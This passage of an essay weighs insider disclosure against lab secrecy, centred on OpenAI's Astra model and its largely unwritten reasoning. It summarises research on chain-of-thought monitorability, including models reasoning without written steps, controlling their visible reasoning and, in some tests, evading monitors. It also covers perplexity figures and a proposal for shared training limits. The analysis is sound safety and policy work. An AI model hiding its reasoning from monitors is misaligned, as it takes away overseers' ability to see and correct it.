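An insider worried about Astra could have given most of the warning without naming the technique. For example, they could have disclosed Astra's opaque serial depth as a multiple of a public model's, the kind of figure Redwood suggests. If OpenAI had published that figure before the launch, the first reactions might have been calmer.

A test of what a model can do without written reasoning gives away even less, because the public can learn how much reasoning has become invisible without a rival learning anything about how OpenAI did it. Understanding AI quotes an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable 5.1 completed 20% of the tasks, its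 odds would be 0.25 and Astra's would be 2.15, a success rate of about 68%.

Neither figure shows what OpenAI plans to do next, and the main concern was whether it would loop the next model ten times as often. To warn about such a plan, an employee would have to describe the direction of the work, for example by writing "the lab is considering designs that would let its models do much more of their reasoning unread". That sentence names no method, though a well-informed rival might guess the method from it.

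A confidential recipient could ask for the rest. TNW points out that companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as OpenAI has, must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Those samples can't show reasoning that never became text, so an employee might help most by telling the AI Office what else to ask. But a public figure might reassure or restrain a rival that has heard only rumours, which the AI Office can't do.

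### OpenAI's publications in November

On 10 November OpenAI published research on the subject that the September article had made so sensitive. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) lists Pachocki and Korbak among its authors, with a note that Korbak did the work while at OpenAI. The researchers studied two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor: how well the model reasons without a written chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes there.

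The researchers found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on model-produced text can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia adds that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading a monitor, so the indicators don't prove deception.

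According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A company that keeps its models readable may therefore have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, which is one reason the researchers and Pachocki all wanted an industry-wide commitment.

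The finding about architecture supports the general link between a model's design and its readability, and that link made The Information's article a safety story. But the finding doesn't show that loops caused Astra's decline, so it doesn't refute what Pachocki said in September.

#### Whether publication shows the secret was harmless

A critic of OpenAI could argue that information the company was willing to publish in November can't have been dangerous ten weeks earlier. That argument is fair for the general link, which researchers had described in print since 2025, but much weaker for the details of Astra's design. OpenAI also didn't say what information the three researchers had supposedly mishandled, so outsiders can't compare it with the study.

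Timing also explains part of the difference. On 1 September Astra wasn't available to the public, but by November rivals had had about two months to test it. The article had made the subject public too, so OpenAI lost less by discussing it. But if the main fact was safe to discuss by November, keeping it quiet in September protected only a few weeks of advantage.

The data OpenAI released on 22 November are better evidence of how it weighs secrecy, because labs normally guard such data. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when predictions are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of x means the model gives the correct next piece of text a geometric average probability of about e⁻ˣ. The last column of the table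 applies that formula.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Rivals can learn something about OpenAI's strategy from such figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz infers from the published graph that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of its progress in those years came from later stages of training. Pretraining then began to improve quickly. This might lead a competitor that had neglected pretraining to invest in it. But the figures don't show how OpenAI made the improvements, and OpenAI measured them on its own code, so rivals can't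 compare them directly with their own scores.

Pachocki wrote that publication gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. An insider considering whether to disclose a secret makes the same kind of proportionality judgement. In the racing models discussed earlier, information about a competitor's position can also make a close race more dangerous. Pachocki released such information in the hope that it would help developers agree on a limit.

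Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can monitor models better, for instance with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that this was a proposal, not an agreement between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. A naive limit would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to it than OpenAI's. Pachocki concedes that companies would need a way to compare their figures.

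OpenAI had a commercial interest in proposing a measure that it already used, but the disclosure still disadvantages the company. OpenAI was entitled to accept that disadvantage because the secret was its own, whereas an employee who published the same graph would have broken a promise. But OpenAI has now released progress figures for the sake of safety, so it can no longer plausibly treat every fact about its progress as too dangerous to share. To withhold a particular fact on those grounds, it would have to explain what the fact would let a rival do.
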